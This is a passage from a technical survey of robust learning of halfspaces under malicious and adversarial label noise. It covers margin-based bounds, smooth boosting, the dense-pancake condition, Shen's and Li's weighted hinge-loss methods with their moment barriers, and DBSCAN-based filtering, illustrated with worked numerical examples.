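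Some researchers have relaxed the goal to avoid strong assumptions. Smoothed agnostic learning compares the learner's error with the error the best halfspace makes after small random changes to the points, so the learner need not match a halfspace that depends on the points' exact positions. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* reports that this approach covers much broader classes of continuous distributions, including sub-Gaussian ones, whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. These results concern wrong labels rather than planted points.

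Whatever the distribution, a learner facing malicious noise can check its final rule on held-out examples. If the rule disagrees with a share e of their labels, its clean error is at most e/(1 − η), up to sampling error, because the disagreements include all its mistakes on clean examples. With e = 1.5% and η = 0.5%, the clean error is at most about 1.51%. So a learner that makes a false assumption about the distribution may end up with a bad rule, but it can detect this as long as future data come from the same distribution as the clean examples.

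## What a wide margin buys without knowledge of the distribution

A wide gap between the classes can make the band algorithm fail, but it helps when the learner has no other information about the data. Suppose all points lie within distance 1 of the origin, the true halfspace is homogeneous, and every clean point lies at least γ from the halfspace's boundary. The clean points may otherwise follow any distribution. The margin γ then replaces the dimension d as the measure of difficulty.

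### Random projection

The learner can first reduce the dimension of the data to m by multiplying every point by a random matrix A with m rows, whose entries are independent normal draws with variance 1/m. The inner product of two projected unit vectors equals the original inner product plus a random error of about 1/√m. The true normal vector w has an inner product of at least γ with y·x for every clean example, so if the error stays below γ/2 for all of them, the projected clean examples still have a margin of about γ/2.

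In general, the projection needs m of order (log n)/γ² dimensions. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.1, about 8,000 dimensions are enough, because the allowed error of 0.05 is then 4.5 standard deviations. The same number is enough whether the original data have 100,000 coordinates or a billion. A halfspace in the projected space is also a halfspace in the original one, since w′·(Ax) = (Aᵀw′)·x. Planted points remain the same fraction of the sample, and the learner can rescale any that the projection makes too long.

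Trying every hyperplane through m projected points is still infeasible, because 10,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions give more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ hyperplanes. The Perceptron allows a shorter search, much like the one based on Gilbert's algorithm. It makes at most 1/γ² corrections when run on the clean examples alone, so the learner can add up the vectors y·x for every sequence of up to 1/γ² examples and keep the halfspace that disagrees with the fewest labels. This takes about n^(1/γ²) attempts, which is polynomial in n for a fixed margin γ. But with n = 10,000, that is 10⁴⁰⁰ attempts at γ = 0.1 and 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.3.

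### Running times when labels are wrong

For adversarial label noise, the theorems compare the learner's error with opt_γ, the smallest fraction of examples that any halfspace misclassifies or places within distance γ of its boundary. This is at least opt, which counts only the misclassified examples. With unlimited computing time, about 1/(ε²γ²) examples are enough for an error of opt_γ + ε in any dimension, or about a million when ε = 1% and γ = 0.1.

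Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019) gave new proper learners in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* and compared them with earlier algorithms. The table shows the best running times known at the time. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and C is any factor above 1.

| Output | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | opt_γ + ε | poly(d) · (1/ε)^Õ(1/γ²) |
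| Halfspace | 1.01·opt_γ + ε | poly(d/ε) · 2^Õ(1/γ²) |
| Halfspace | C·opt_γ + ε | poly(d) · (1/ε)^Õ(1/(Cγ)²) |
| Halfspace (Perceptron) | opt_γ/γ + ε | poly(d, 1/ε, 1/γ) |
| Any rule | opt_γ + ε | poly(d/ε) · 2^Õ(1/γ) |
| Any rule | C·opt_γ + ε | poly(d/ε) · 2^Õ(1/(Cγ)) |

The first row is Ben-David and Simon's algorithm from 2000, and the second and third are the new results. The learner in the second row starts from w = 0 and repeatedly examines the points on which its current halfspace fails, meaning those it does not place at distance γ/2 or more on the correct side. Let w* be the best normal vector. If w fails on noticeably more than an opt_γ share of the examples, then w* places a fair share of those failures at distance γ or more on the correct side. Each of these points has a projection of at least γ/2 on w* − w, so the failures have a large second moment in that direction.

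Points of length at most 1 cannot have large second moments in many perpendicular directions, because their second moments along any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. The learner computes the few directions where the second moments are largest, guesses the part of w* − w that lies in those directions, and adds it to w. It tries every guess on a fine grid and keeps the best halfspace it finds. To reach an error of 2·opt_γ + ε, it guesses along at most about 8/γ² directions over all rounds, which is 800 at γ = 0.1. The number of combined guesses is exponential in the number of directions.

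Improper learners are faster because they can fit a polynomial. A polynomial in w·x with degree of order 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors, can rise from about −1 to about +1 between −γ and γ. The learner expands the points into more coordinates and solves a convex problem there. At γ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponential factor in the running time is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for the proper learner. But the known improper learners also need a number of examples exponential in 1/γ, while the proper learner needs only 1/(ε²γ²).

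The Perceptron's factor of 1/γ is typical of methods based on a convex loss. If the hinge loss reaches zero at distance γ, an example at distance 1 on the wrong side has a loss of 1 + 1/γ, which is 11 at γ = 0.1. A halfspace that misclassifies 1% of the examples can therefore have an average loss of 0.11. The same gap between loss and error rate affects learners that must protect the privacy of individual examples. The preprint *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) notes that efficient private learners exist for data with a margin, but their guarantees are relative to margin-based losses rather than to opt.

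### How much faster a learner could be

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that their proper learner is nearly as fast as possible under a randomised form of the exponential time hypothesis. For any constant factor C, a proper learner needs time about 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))), where o(1) tends to zero. Their reduction turns a constraint problem of size N into data with a margin of about 1/√N. A learner running in time 2^((1/γ)^1.99) would therefore solve the problem in time about 2^(N^0.995), which the hypothesis rules out.

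Insisting on C = 1 makes the problem harder still. No proper learner reaches opt_γ + ε in time f(1/γ)·poly(d, 1/ε), however fast the function f grows, unless one can find k-cliques in a graph much faster than complexity theorists expect. A k-clique is a set of k vertices that are all joined to each other. In the reduction, each vertex i gets a coordinate wᵢ, and a further coordinate w₀ serves as a positive constant. The examples express two kinds of condition:

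- For every pair of vertices i and j without an edge, wᵢ + wⱼ ≤ 1.1·w₀/√k.
- For every vertex i, wᵢ ≥ 0.9·w₀/√k.

The examples of the first kind are weighted so heavily that a good halfspace must satisfy them all. If two vertices both satisfy the second condition, their sum is at least 1.8·w₀/√k, so an edge must join them. These vertices therefore form a clique, and minimising mistakes means finding the largest clique. Because the conditions use 0.9 and 1.1 instead of 1, the best halfspace also has a margin of order 1/√k.

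These bounds apply only to proper learners. For improper ones, Daniely's theorem rules out a running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ, because it covers margins of 1/poly(d). The algorithms in the table do not contradict it, since at γ = 1/√d the factor 2^(1/γ) is 2^√d, which grows faster than any polynomial in d. The improper and proper learners run in polynomial time only if γ is at least about 1/log d and 1/√log d respectively, up to smaller factors. With natural logarithms and constants ignored, these thresholds are 0.11 and 0.33 at d = 10,000.

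### Smooth boosting

Under malicious noise, the true halfspace fails only on planted points, so opt_γ is at most about η. A learner with error C·opt_γ therefore reaches clean error ε if η is at most about ε/C. The exponential-time learners, with C close to 1, tolerate noise of order ε, while the Perceptron tolerates noise of order εγ. In *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (2003), Servedio matched the Perceptron's tolerance with a method that directly limits each planted example's influence.

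Boosting combines many weak rules, each slightly better than chance, into one accurate rule. After each round it gives more weight to the examples that earlier rules handled badly and fits the next weak rule to the reweighted sample. Planted examples are often among these, so AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, can end up putting most of its weight on a few planted examples. Servedio cites experiments in which AdaBoost did poorly on noisy data.

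Servedio's weak rule applies the averaging rule to the weighted sample. It computes the weighted average z of the vectors y·x and gives each point the score z·x/‖z‖, which lies between −1 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.1 and planted examples carry 2.5% of the weight. The clean examples contribute at least 0.975 × 0.1 = 0.0975 to z·w, where w is the true normal vector, and the planted ones subtract at most 0.025. So z·w is at least 0.0725, and the average of y times the score is at least as large. A single rule can misclassify many points, but it is better than chance.

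His algorithm, SmoothBoost, combines such rules as follows:

1. Give every example the weight 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, fit a weak rule to the weighted sample, and record its scores.
3. For each example, add up y times the score over all rounds so far, minus a small constant θ per round. If the total is negative, the example's weight is 1. Otherwise the weight shrinks exponentially as the total grows.
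4. Stop when the average weight falls below ε/4. Classify new points by the sign of the average score.

Until the algorithm stops, the average weight is at least ε/4 and no weight exceeds 1, so no example has more than 4/ε times its equal share of the weight, or 400 times at ε = 1%. If at most 62 examples in a million are planted, they never have more than 2.5% of the weight, and every round produces a useful rule. Each example with a negative total still has weight 1, so when the algorithm stops, less than a fraction ε/4 of the examples can have a negative total. The final rule is therefore correct on almost the whole sample. It is also a halfspace, because an average of linear scores is linear.

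Servedio proves that this works for η up to εγ/32, or 31 examples per million here, with a sample size of order 1/(εγ)², up to logarithmic factors. It takes at most about 128/(εγ²) rounds, which is 1.3 million at these values, but each round only computes a weighted average. He also proves that no boosting algorithm can guarantee a cap tighter by more than a constant factor, because such an algorithm would tolerate more malicious noise than Kearns and Li's limit allows.

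### A better weak rule

Any improvement therefore had to come from the weak rule. Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, found one that ignores the data, so the adversary cannot influence it. The rule is a random hyperplane through the origin, with its positive side chosen so that its normal vector makes an acute angle with that of the true hyperplane. It classifies any point with margin γ correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ/π.

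A majority vote over k such halfspaces does better. Counted as +1 or −1, the votes add up to about 2kγ/π on the correct side, with random fluctuations of about √k. The advantage over chance therefore grows from order γ to order γ√k. The learner doesn't know which side of each random hyperplane to call positive, but all k guesses are right with probability 2^(−k). With k = log₂(1/γ), this probability is about γ, so the learner can draw polynomially many majority votes and test them on the weighted sample. The adversary can affect only this test. Combining these majority votes with a smooth boosting algorithm gives a learner that tolerates noise of order εγ√(log(1/γ)) for every γ below 1/7.

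The table gives the tolerances at ε = 1% in corrupted examples per million, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms.

| Method | Noise tolerance | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron or SmoothBoost | εγ | 1,000 | 100 |
| Boosted votes of random halfspaces | εγ√log(1/γ) | 1,500 | 210 |
| Upper limit for any algorithm, arbitrary data | ε/(1 + ε) | 9,901 | 9,901 |

The improvement is mainly of theoretical interest. With the constants in the two proofs, the newer bound is about εγ√log(1/γ)/10,000, compared with εγ/32 for SmoothBoost. The newer bound is larger only if √log(1/γ) exceeds 300, which is far above its value for any realistic margin. However, Long and Servedio did not try to optimise their constants.

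They asked for either a higher tolerance or a proof of hardness. The lower bounds for label noise partly answer this. They carry over to malicious noise by the same argument as Daniely's theorem, so the results of Diakonikolas and colleagues imply that no polynomial-time proper learner tolerates noise of order εγᶜ for some small constant c > 0. This assumes the Sliding Scale Conjecture and that randomised algorithms cannot efficiently solve every problem in NP. A tolerance of ε√γ, which is 1,000 per million at ε = γ = 0.01, may still be possible.

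### Why convex losses stop at order εγ

Long and Servedio proved that no method that minimises a convex loss can tolerate as much corruption as the boosted votes, which do not minimise one. In their main example, the clean data lies at only two points in the plane. For ε = 1% and γ = 0.1, 2% of it is at about (0.1, 0) and 98% is at (0, 1), all labelled positive. The adversary places half of its examples at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), all labelled negative.

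Suppose the learner minimises the average of φ(y w·x), where φ is any convex surrogate that is decreasing at 0. At w₁ = 0, every example on the first axis has w·x = 0, so the slope of φ is the same for all of them, and only their number and distance from the origin matter. With η = 0.5%, the clean examples push w₁ up with strength 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, while the planted ones at (1, 0) push it down with strength 0.0025. The minimum therefore lies at a negative w₁, and the rule misclassifies the point (0.1, 0), which holds 2% of the clean data, twice the target error.

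On large samples, the same thing happens for any η above about 4εγ. The theorem uses 16εγ to allow for chance variation. A regulariser such as ‖w‖² does not help, because it is flat at w₁ = 0. Long and Servedio assume a differentiable φ, which excludes the hinge loss because of its corner at 1. But the argument only uses the slope at 0, so it also covers a soft-margin support vector machine without an offset b. A learner that counts disagreements gets the example right, because the true halfspace disagrees only with the planted 0.5%.

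The proof does not cover learners that reweight the sample before minimising the loss. In the example, the planted points supply more than 90% of the second moment along the first axis. A variance filter can use this only if the learner knows how much the clean data vary, and the learner cannot infer that from the margin.

### How realistic a wide margin is

A margin of 0.1 is a strong assumption when the data have many coordinates. Gaussian points in d dimensions, scaled to length 1, typically lie about 1/√d from any fixed hyperplane through the origin, and some lie arbitrarily close to it, so they have no margin. The assumption therefore excludes the distributions for which the band algorithm works.

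Irrelevant features also shrink the margin. Suppose points with 100 coordinates have length 10 and lie at least 2 from the true hyperplane, so that γ = 0.2 after scaling. Adding 9,900 random coordinates with variance 1 raises the length to about 100 and lowers γ to 0.02, although the classes are as far apart as before. The noise that smooth boosting tolerates also falls tenfold. The margin stays constant only if the new coordinates help separate the classes about as much as the old ones do.

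For yes-or-no features, the margin can be narrower still. The April 2026 preprint *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, which studies intersections of halfspaces, notes that a halfspace with small integer weights has a margin of at least 1/poly(d) on such data. For a majority vote over an odd number d of features, the margin is exactly 1/d after scaling, or about 0.0001 at d = 10,001.

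Once γ falls below about 1/√d, assuming a margin no longer reduces the number of examples needed. The d unit vectors along the coordinate axes can be separated with margin 1/√d under any labeling, by a w whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. Below this margin, random projection would need more than d dimensions, and Diakonikolas and colleagues note that plain enumeration, in time 2^O(d/ε²), is faster than their algorithm. The noise tolerance of εγ remains an advantage until γ falls to about 1/d, as Shen points out. At d = 10,000 and γ = ε = 0.01, it allows 100 corrupted examples per million, compared with 1 per million for Kearns and Li's conversion.

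A few clean points near the hyperplane can also use up the noise tolerance. Servedio's weak rule needs most of the weight to be on examples with margin γ, so a clean example without that margin counts against the limit as much as a planted one. At γ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the limit is reached when 0.1% of the clean points lie within 0.1 of the hyperplane, even if the adversary does nothing. A smaller γ would exclude fewer clean points, but it would reduce the tolerance in proportion.

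## Combining a margin with clustered data

Boosting on data with a margin tolerates malicious noise of order εγ, up to a logarithmic factor, and the band algorithm for log-concave data tolerates noise of order ε. In both cases, a smaller target error ε requires cleaner training data. Shen proved in 2025 that an efficient learner can tolerate the same noise rate for every target error if the clean data have a wide enough margin and also form a few log-concave clusters. The required margin grows slowly as ε shrinks.

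Clusters centred away from the hyperplane can have a margin for almost all of their points, whereas a Gaussian centred on the hyperplane has none. Suppose d = 10,000 and each cluster is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01 in every direction. A typical point lies about 1 from the centre of its cluster, but the probability that its distance from any fixed hyperplane differs from the centre's by more than 0.05 is less than one in a million. If every centre is 0.15 from the true hyperplane, almost every clean point has a margin of at least 0.1.

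Each assumption makes up for a weakness of the other. On Gaussian data without a margin, any tilt in the hyperplane reduces accuracy, while a margin allows some tilt without loss of accuracy. Clustering limits how much the clean data vary in any direction, which a margin alone does not, so a learner can detect when planted points have too much influence in one direction. With only a few clusters, the error floor of order η also disappears at low noise rates, because the adversary cannot disguise a whole cluster.

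### Dense pancakes

Talwar introduced the condition that makes this precise. Take a unit vector w and a half-width τ. The pancake of an example (x, y) is the set of all examples (x′, y′) with

|y′(w·x′) − y(w·x)| ≤ τ.

If we replace each example by the point yx, as in the one-class problem, its pancake is a slab of thickness 2τ centered on yx and perpendicular to w. The pancake is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean data. The dense pancake condition requires that, for every w, all but a fraction β of the clean examples have ρ-dense pancakes.

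High dimension makes this condition easier to satisfy. Suppose the positive examples form one Gaussian cluster like those above and the negative examples form its mirror image, so that the points yx form a single cluster. Two random points in this cluster are about 1.4 apart, but their projections on any fixed w usually differ by only about 0.01. If τ = 0.05, which is five standard deviations of the projection, then any point within τ of the centre along w has a pancake that contains at least half the cluster. Fewer than one point in a million lies further out, so the condition holds with ρ = 1/2 and β below 10⁻⁶.

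In a mixture of k equally large clusters, the guaranteed density falls by a factor of k, because a pancake around a point in one cluster may contain no points from the others. Shifting the whole data set or appending a constant coordinate doesn't affect the condition. A sample of order d/ρ, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for the condition to hold on the training data too, with slightly worse parameters.

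### Why the hinge loss gets these points right

Talwar studied a soft-margin support vector machine that limits the length of w to at most 1/γ, instead of penalising long w, and minimises the total hinge loss. Suppose that the minimising w misclassifies a clean example whose pancake is ρ-dense, and that τ is at most γ/2.

1. Every example in the pancake is at most γ/2 on the correct side of the hyperplane. Since w has length at most 1/γ, y′(w·x′) is at most 1/2, so the hinge loss still has its full slope there.
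2. Each clean example in the pancake therefore pulls w in the direction y′x′. The component of this pull along the true unit normal vector is at least γ. With (1 − η)n clean examples, the total pull from the pancake is at least ρ(1 − η)γn.
3. The other clean examples either pull towards the true normal vector as well or have zero slope.
4. The corrupted examples can push back with at most L, the length of the longest vector obtained by multiplying each of them by a number between −1 and 1 and adding the results.

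If the minimum w lies inside the allowed ball, all the pulls must cancel. They cannot cancel if ρ(1 − η)γn exceeds L, so in that case w must classify the example correctly. If w has length exactly 1/γ, the pulls only have to cancel in directions perpendicular to w. Talwar then repeats the argument along the part of the true normal vector perpendicular to w, where each clean example in the pancake contributes at least √(γ² − τ²), or 0.87γ.

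In the example with γ = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, planted points of length at most 1 give L ≤ ηn. The argument works when η/(1 − η) is below about 0.043, which allows a noise rate of 4%. On a large enough sample, the clean error is then less than one in a million. The guaranteed error is β, which depends on the clean data and can be far smaller than η. The proof uses only the slopes of the hinge loss, so the loss may be large on many examples.

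### Talwar's tolerances

For malicious and nasty noise, L can be as large as ηn, so the noise tolerance is of order γρ. With a fixed number of clusters, the tolerance is of order γ and no longer depends on ε. A sample size of order d·log(1/γ) + log(1/β) is enough.

For flipped labels, where L is much smaller, Talwar obtains a constant tolerance if γ is at least a constant times log(1/β)/√d and the cluster centres lie within a distance of order γ from the origin. His bound requires the second condition because all points in a cluster share the component along its centre, so flipping m of their labels can produce a push of m times the centre's length.

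Long and Servedio's limit of order εγ for convex losses still holds. In their example, only 2% of the clean data lie at the point (0.1, 0), so for some directions w the pancake around that point has density ρ = 2%, which is 2ε. A tolerance of order γρ is then of order εγ, which matches their theorem. Talwar gets a larger tolerance by assuming that almost no clean point is this isolated.

The proof needs dense pancakes only along the direction that the learner returns. A learner with a clean validation set can check that one direction, which is easier than checking every direction. The result can still hold if some clean points violate the margin, because they can be counted as corrupted. If 0.5% of the clean data violate it, the effective noise rate and the error bound both rise by about 0.5 percentage points.

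### Shen's weights

To tolerate a constant rate of malicious noise, the learner has to stop planted points from all pulling in the same direction. Shen's 2025 algorithm does this with the soft outlier removal that Awasthi and colleagues developed for the band algorithm. It first drops points with extremely large norms and then proceeds in two steps.

1. Find weights qᵢ between 0 and 1 that add up to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is twice the assumed upper bound on η. For every unit vector v, the average of qᵢ(v·xᵢ)² over the sample must be at most σ̄², a limit based on how much the clean data can vary.
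2. Minimise the weighted hinge loss Σ qᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ) over all w of length at most 1/γ, and scale the result to length 1.

Awasthi and colleagues recompute the weights in every round and use them to limit the value of the hinge loss. Shen computes them once and uses them to limit its slopes. Ideally, the weights would minimise the corrupted points' combined pull directly, but the learner doesn't know which points are corrupted. It therefore limits the variance of the whole weighted sample. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the corrupted points then satisfy, for every unit vector v,

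Σ qᵢ|v·xᵢ| ≤ √(Σ qᵢ) · √(Σ qᵢ(v·xᵢ)²) ≤ √ξ · σ̄n,

where the sums run over the corrupted points only. This also bounds L for the weighted sample.

The clean points in a ρ-dense pancake keep a total weight of at least (ρ − 2ξ)n, so their pull is of order ργn. If γ and σ̄ are both of order 1/√d, the dimension cancels, and the clean points' pull exceeds that of the corrupted points if √ξ is below a constant times ρ. Unlike the older variance filter for data on the sphere, this method doesn't need √η to be below ε, because it tolerates a small constant tilt.

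### The conditions at d = 10,000

Shen's theorem guarantees a clean error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, in polynomial time, under these conditions:

- The target error ε is below 2/3.
- A homogeneous halfspace separates the clean sample with margin γ ≥ 16 log(2/ε)/√d.
- The clean points come from at most 64 equally likely log-concave clusters, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction.
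- Every cluster centre lies within distance r of the origin, where r ≤ 2γ.
- The malicious noise rate is at most 2⁻³².
- The sample size is 2¹⁷ · d · log⁴(8d/(εδ)).

The learner also needs γ, r and an upper bound on η as inputs. For d = 10,000 and ε = δ = 1%, the margin must be at least 0.85. A cluster's standard deviation is at most 0.01 in any direction, so every clean point must lie at least 85 standard deviations from the hyperplane.

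The noise rate can be at most one corrupted example in 4.3 billion. The sample has about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ examples, of which about 54,000 may be corrupted. At four bytes per coordinate, the sample would take up about nine exabytes (9 × 10¹⁸ bytes).

Simpler methods do better at these values. Linear programming needs about a million examples, up to logarithmic factors, and at this noise rate a sample of that size has only a 0.02% chance of containing a corrupted example. Servedio's SmoothBoost has an explicit tolerance of εγ/32 for points of length at most 1. Almost all the clean points here have length at most 2, so the rescaled margin is at least about 0.43. SmoothBoost therefore tolerates about 130 corrupted examples per million, more than 500,000 times as many as Shen's theorem allows. At d = 10,000, Shen's bound is larger only when ε is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Shen's theorem is important because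 its tolerance stays fixed as ε shrinks, while the older bounds go to zero.

The tolerated noise rate η is so small largely because the proof bounds √η, and the bound must be squared. With 64 clusters, Shen guarantees a pancake density of 1/256, and √η must be below a small fraction of that. The last inequality in his proof would allow a noise rate of 2⁻²⁸, or 2⁻¹⁸ (about four corrupted examples per million) with two clusters instead of 64. Shen says that he made little effort to optimise the constants, but also that his approach cannot get close to a noise rate of 1/2. With 64 clusters and a noise rate of 1/65 (about 1.5%), even a learner with unlimited time cannot guarantee an error below 0.78%, because the adversary can disguise one whole cluster. It is unknown where the limit for efficient learners lies between 2⁻³² and 1.5%.

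A second theorem replaces the margin requirement on every clean point with a requirement that the cluster centres lie at least (64/√d)·log²(d/(εδ)) from the hyperplane. For the same values of d, ε and δ, this distance is 217, while a typical point is at most about 1 from its centre.

Li found a small gap in the published proof. One sampling step assumes that the upper bound on η is at least 1/8, but the theorem requires it to be at most 2⁻³². A larger sample closes the gap, and the sample in this example is already large enough.

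Li also describes a 2025 preprint by Zeng and Shen that extends the method to sparse halfspaces, in which only a few of the d weights are non-zero. The goal is to use this sparsity to learn from fewer examples. The noise limit is again 2⁻³², and the margin must be of the same order as before.

### What a variance test cannot detect

In an August 2026 preprint, Li attributes both the tiny noise rate and the logarithm in the margin to using weights that depend only on second moments. Suppose η = 1%, the clean data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 along some direction, and the adversary puts its points ten standard deviations out in that direction. These points add 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the second moment, as much as the clean data contribute. Shen's limit on the variance is at least twice the clean value, so weights that keep all these points can satisfy it.

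The planted points exert a pull of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 per training example, or √η. If they looked like ordinary clean points, the pull would be only about 0.01. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is therefore tight here, and a different proof using the same variance condition would not improve it.

The fourth moment reveals the planted points because they add 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100 to it. For clean data with variance 1, the fourth moment is 3 if the distribution is Gaussian and 6 if it is Laplace, with a density that falls exponentially on both sides.

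At most 1/(1 + c²) of the points can sit c standard deviations from the mean without changing the mean or variance of the whole distribution. For c = 10, this is 0.99%. Li obtains the corresponding limit for any number of moments from the Christoffel function, which gives the largest probability that a distribution with the same moments can put on a single point. Statisticians already use this function to detect outliers. A larger sample doesn't lower the limit, because it only makes the estimates of the same moments more accurate.

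Li also proves that no other way of choosing weights based on variance avoids the √η rate in every case. In this construction, the clean data include two small clusters at ±1/√η standard deviations, and the adversary draws its points from the same clusters. At η = 1%, the clusters' clean points make up 2% of the sample and the planted points 1%. A learner that ignores labels cannot tell the planted points from the clean ones in these clusters, so if it can remove at most 2% of the sample's weight, it leaves at least a third of the planted points' weight on average.

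This construction doesn't fully explain Shen's small constant. With clusters of equal size, it needs about 1/η of them, which exceeds his limit of 64 when η is below 1/64. Li's claim that fourth moments solve the problem on this data set is also doubtful. The genuine outlying clusters raise the clean fourth moment as well, so a test must either tolerate these clusters and let the planted points through, or discard clean and planted points together. Li assumes a bound on the clean moments whose constant does not depend on the number of clusters. But if one of K equal clusters lies √K standard deviations out, the fourth moment is about K/4 times the squared variance, which grows with K. For a fixed number of clusters, a bound does hold with a larger constant.

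### What higher moments gain and cost

Li's algorithm replaces the variance condition with a limit on the average of qᵢ(v·xᵢ)^(2t), for a chosen whole number t. Shen's algorithm is the case t = 1. Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz and limits the corrupted points' pull to

C · t · η^(1 − 1/(2t)) · σ̄n,

where C is an unspecified constant. The exponent of η rises from 1/2 towards 1, but the factor t grows too, because log-concave distributions can have large high moments.

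The learner checks the condition in all directions at once by searching for a sum-of-squares proof, which requires a matrix with one row for every product of t coordinates. The table gives the bound divided by σ̄n, with C = 1.

| Highest moment used | Bound at η = 1% | Bound at η = 10⁻⁶ | Rows in the matrix at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.000063 | 5 × 10⁷ |
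| 6 | 0.065 | 0.000030 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 | 0.071 | 0.000022 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

At η = 1%, fourth moments improve the bound by a factor of 1.6, and higher moments give a slightly worse bound than fourth moments. The gain is larger at lower noise rates. In general, the running time is n^O(t) and the sample size is d^O(t) times a polynomial in 1/ε.

Using fourth moments instead of second moments also raises the tolerated noise rate, which becomes proportional to the 4/3 power of a small number rather than its square. If C is 1 and the other constants stay as in Shen's theorem, the rate rises from 2⁻³² to about one in seven million. It cannot exceed a quarter of the pancake density, or about 0.1% when the density is 1/256.

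### Margin against degree

The logarithm in the margin comes from clean points far from the centre of their cluster. A pancake around such a point may extend at most γ/2 to either side, but it must reach back to where most of the cluster lies. In a Laplace distribution, 1% of points lie more than 3.3 standard deviations from the centre, and one in a million lies more than 9.8 away. This distance grows like log(1/ε), and so does Shen's margin. For Gaussian clusters, the distance grows only like √log(1/ε).

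Li asked how many moments are needed to prove that a slab far from the centre contains any clean points. A standard Gaussian has 2.3% of its probability in the slab between 2 and 4. A distribution that puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and 1 has the same first three moments but no probability in that slab. A distribution with probability 2/3 on 0 and 1/6 on each of √3 and −√3 matches the first five moments and also leaves the slab empty. The first five moments alone are therefore not enough to prove that the slab contains anything.

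The matching distribution on four points has its outermost point at 2.33, inside the slab. The outermost point moves outward slowly as more points are added. For a slab c standard deviations from the centre, the proof requires moments up to order c² if the tails are Gaussian and up to order c if they are exponential. In both cases, it requires moments up to order log(1/ε) to reach the points that matter for a target error ε.

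Li presents this as a trade-off. A learner can assume a wider margin and use only variances, or keep the margin at order 1/√d and use about log(1/ε) moments, which takes time n^Θ(log(1/ε)). The lower bound shows that a few moments are not enough when the margin is narrow, but it doesn't show that more moments would preserve the constant noise rate. In a Laplace cluster, a slab extending one standard deviation to either side of a point holds about 2% of the cluster if the point is 3.3 standard deviations from the center, and about two millionths if it is 9.8 away. No test can prove that the slab is denser than it is, and the tolerated noise rate is at most a quarter of the density, so the rate would again shrink with ε.

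These barriers apply only to learners that choose the weights in a single step and use no information about the clean distribution beyond a limited number of its moments. They do not rule out other efficient algorithms, and Li notes that they are not SQ lower bounds. Li proves the margin barrier for one direction at a time. Beyond second moments, it is open whether the barrier extends to a search over all directions together.

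The barriers do not apply to repeated filtering. Li cites a 2025 algorithm of this kind that reaches an error of 2η + ε on Gaussian data without a margin. The band algorithm also works in rounds, and Shen expects that running his weighted hinge minimisation inside it would reduce the required margin to order 1/√d. Li gives a heuristic calculation that suggests the same, but one of its steps is unproven.

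## Low intrinsic dimension and filters tested on data

Data with 10,000 coordinates may vary in only a few directions. Neighbouring pixels of an image, for example, mostly change together. Clean points can then lie so close together that a learner can recognise planted points by their distance from the rest. Ding and colleagues proved that a standard clustering method can do this, in the same 2021 paper as their NP-hardness result. Their theorem requires very large samples, so the evidence for such filters comes mainly from experiments.

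### Doubling dimension

The doubling dimension ρ of a set of points is the smallest number such that 2^ρ balls of radius r can always cover the part of the set inside a ball of radius 2r. Points spread along a straight line have ρ = 1, because two intervals of half the length cover any interval. On a flat sheet, a ball of radius 2r contains a disc that takes seven discs of half the radius to cover, so ρ = log₂ 7, or about 2.8, whether the sheet lies in a space with 3 coordinates or 10,000. Points spread evenly in all d directions have ρ of order d.

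Small errors in every coordinate can hide a low dimension. Suppose the points lie on a flat sheet except for independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each of their 10,000 coordinates. Each point is then about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 away from the sheet, in its own direction, so almost any two points are at least 1.4 apart. The data look like a sheet only at distances well above 1.4.

### DBSCAN and its guarantee

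DBSCAN, a clustering method from 1996, takes a radius r and a number m. A core point has more than m sample points within distance r. A border point has fewer but lies within r of a core point, and all other points are outliers. DBSCAN links core and border points that are within r of each other, and each connected group is a cluster. Laishram and Phoha used DBSCAN in 2016 to protect support vector machines but gave no theoretical analysis. Ding and colleagues run it on the positive and negative examples separately, keep the largest cluster of each, and train an ordinary support vector machine on those two clusters.

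Their theorem makes these assumptions about each class, where δ is a distance and no longer a failure probability:

- The clean points are independent draws from a connected region with diameter Δ and doubling dimension ρ.
- Every planted point lies more than δ from that region.
- The region's boundary is smooth, with a radius of curvature of at least δ everywhere.
- Clean points outnumber planted ones.

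If the sample is large enough and r = δ, then with constant probability the largest cluster is exactly the set of clean points.

The proof assumes a large sample, in which every ball of radius δ inside the region contains more than m clean points. Every clean point is therefore a core or border point. No planted point lies within δ of a clean one, so no cluster contains both kinds. Because the region is connected, the clean points form a single cluster.

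The last step has a gap. On a line, the clean points could form clumps 1.9δ apart. Every interval of length 2δ would then contain a clump, but no link of length δ would join one clump to the next. Requiring more than m points in every ball of radius δ/5 fixes this step, but it replaces Δ/δ with 5Δ/δ in the sample bound.

### How many examples the theorem needs

For evenly spread points, the dominant term in the required sample size is

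ρ · (Δ/δ)^(2ρ) · ((1 + κ)/(1 − κ))^(2ρ) · (1/κ)^(ρ+2),

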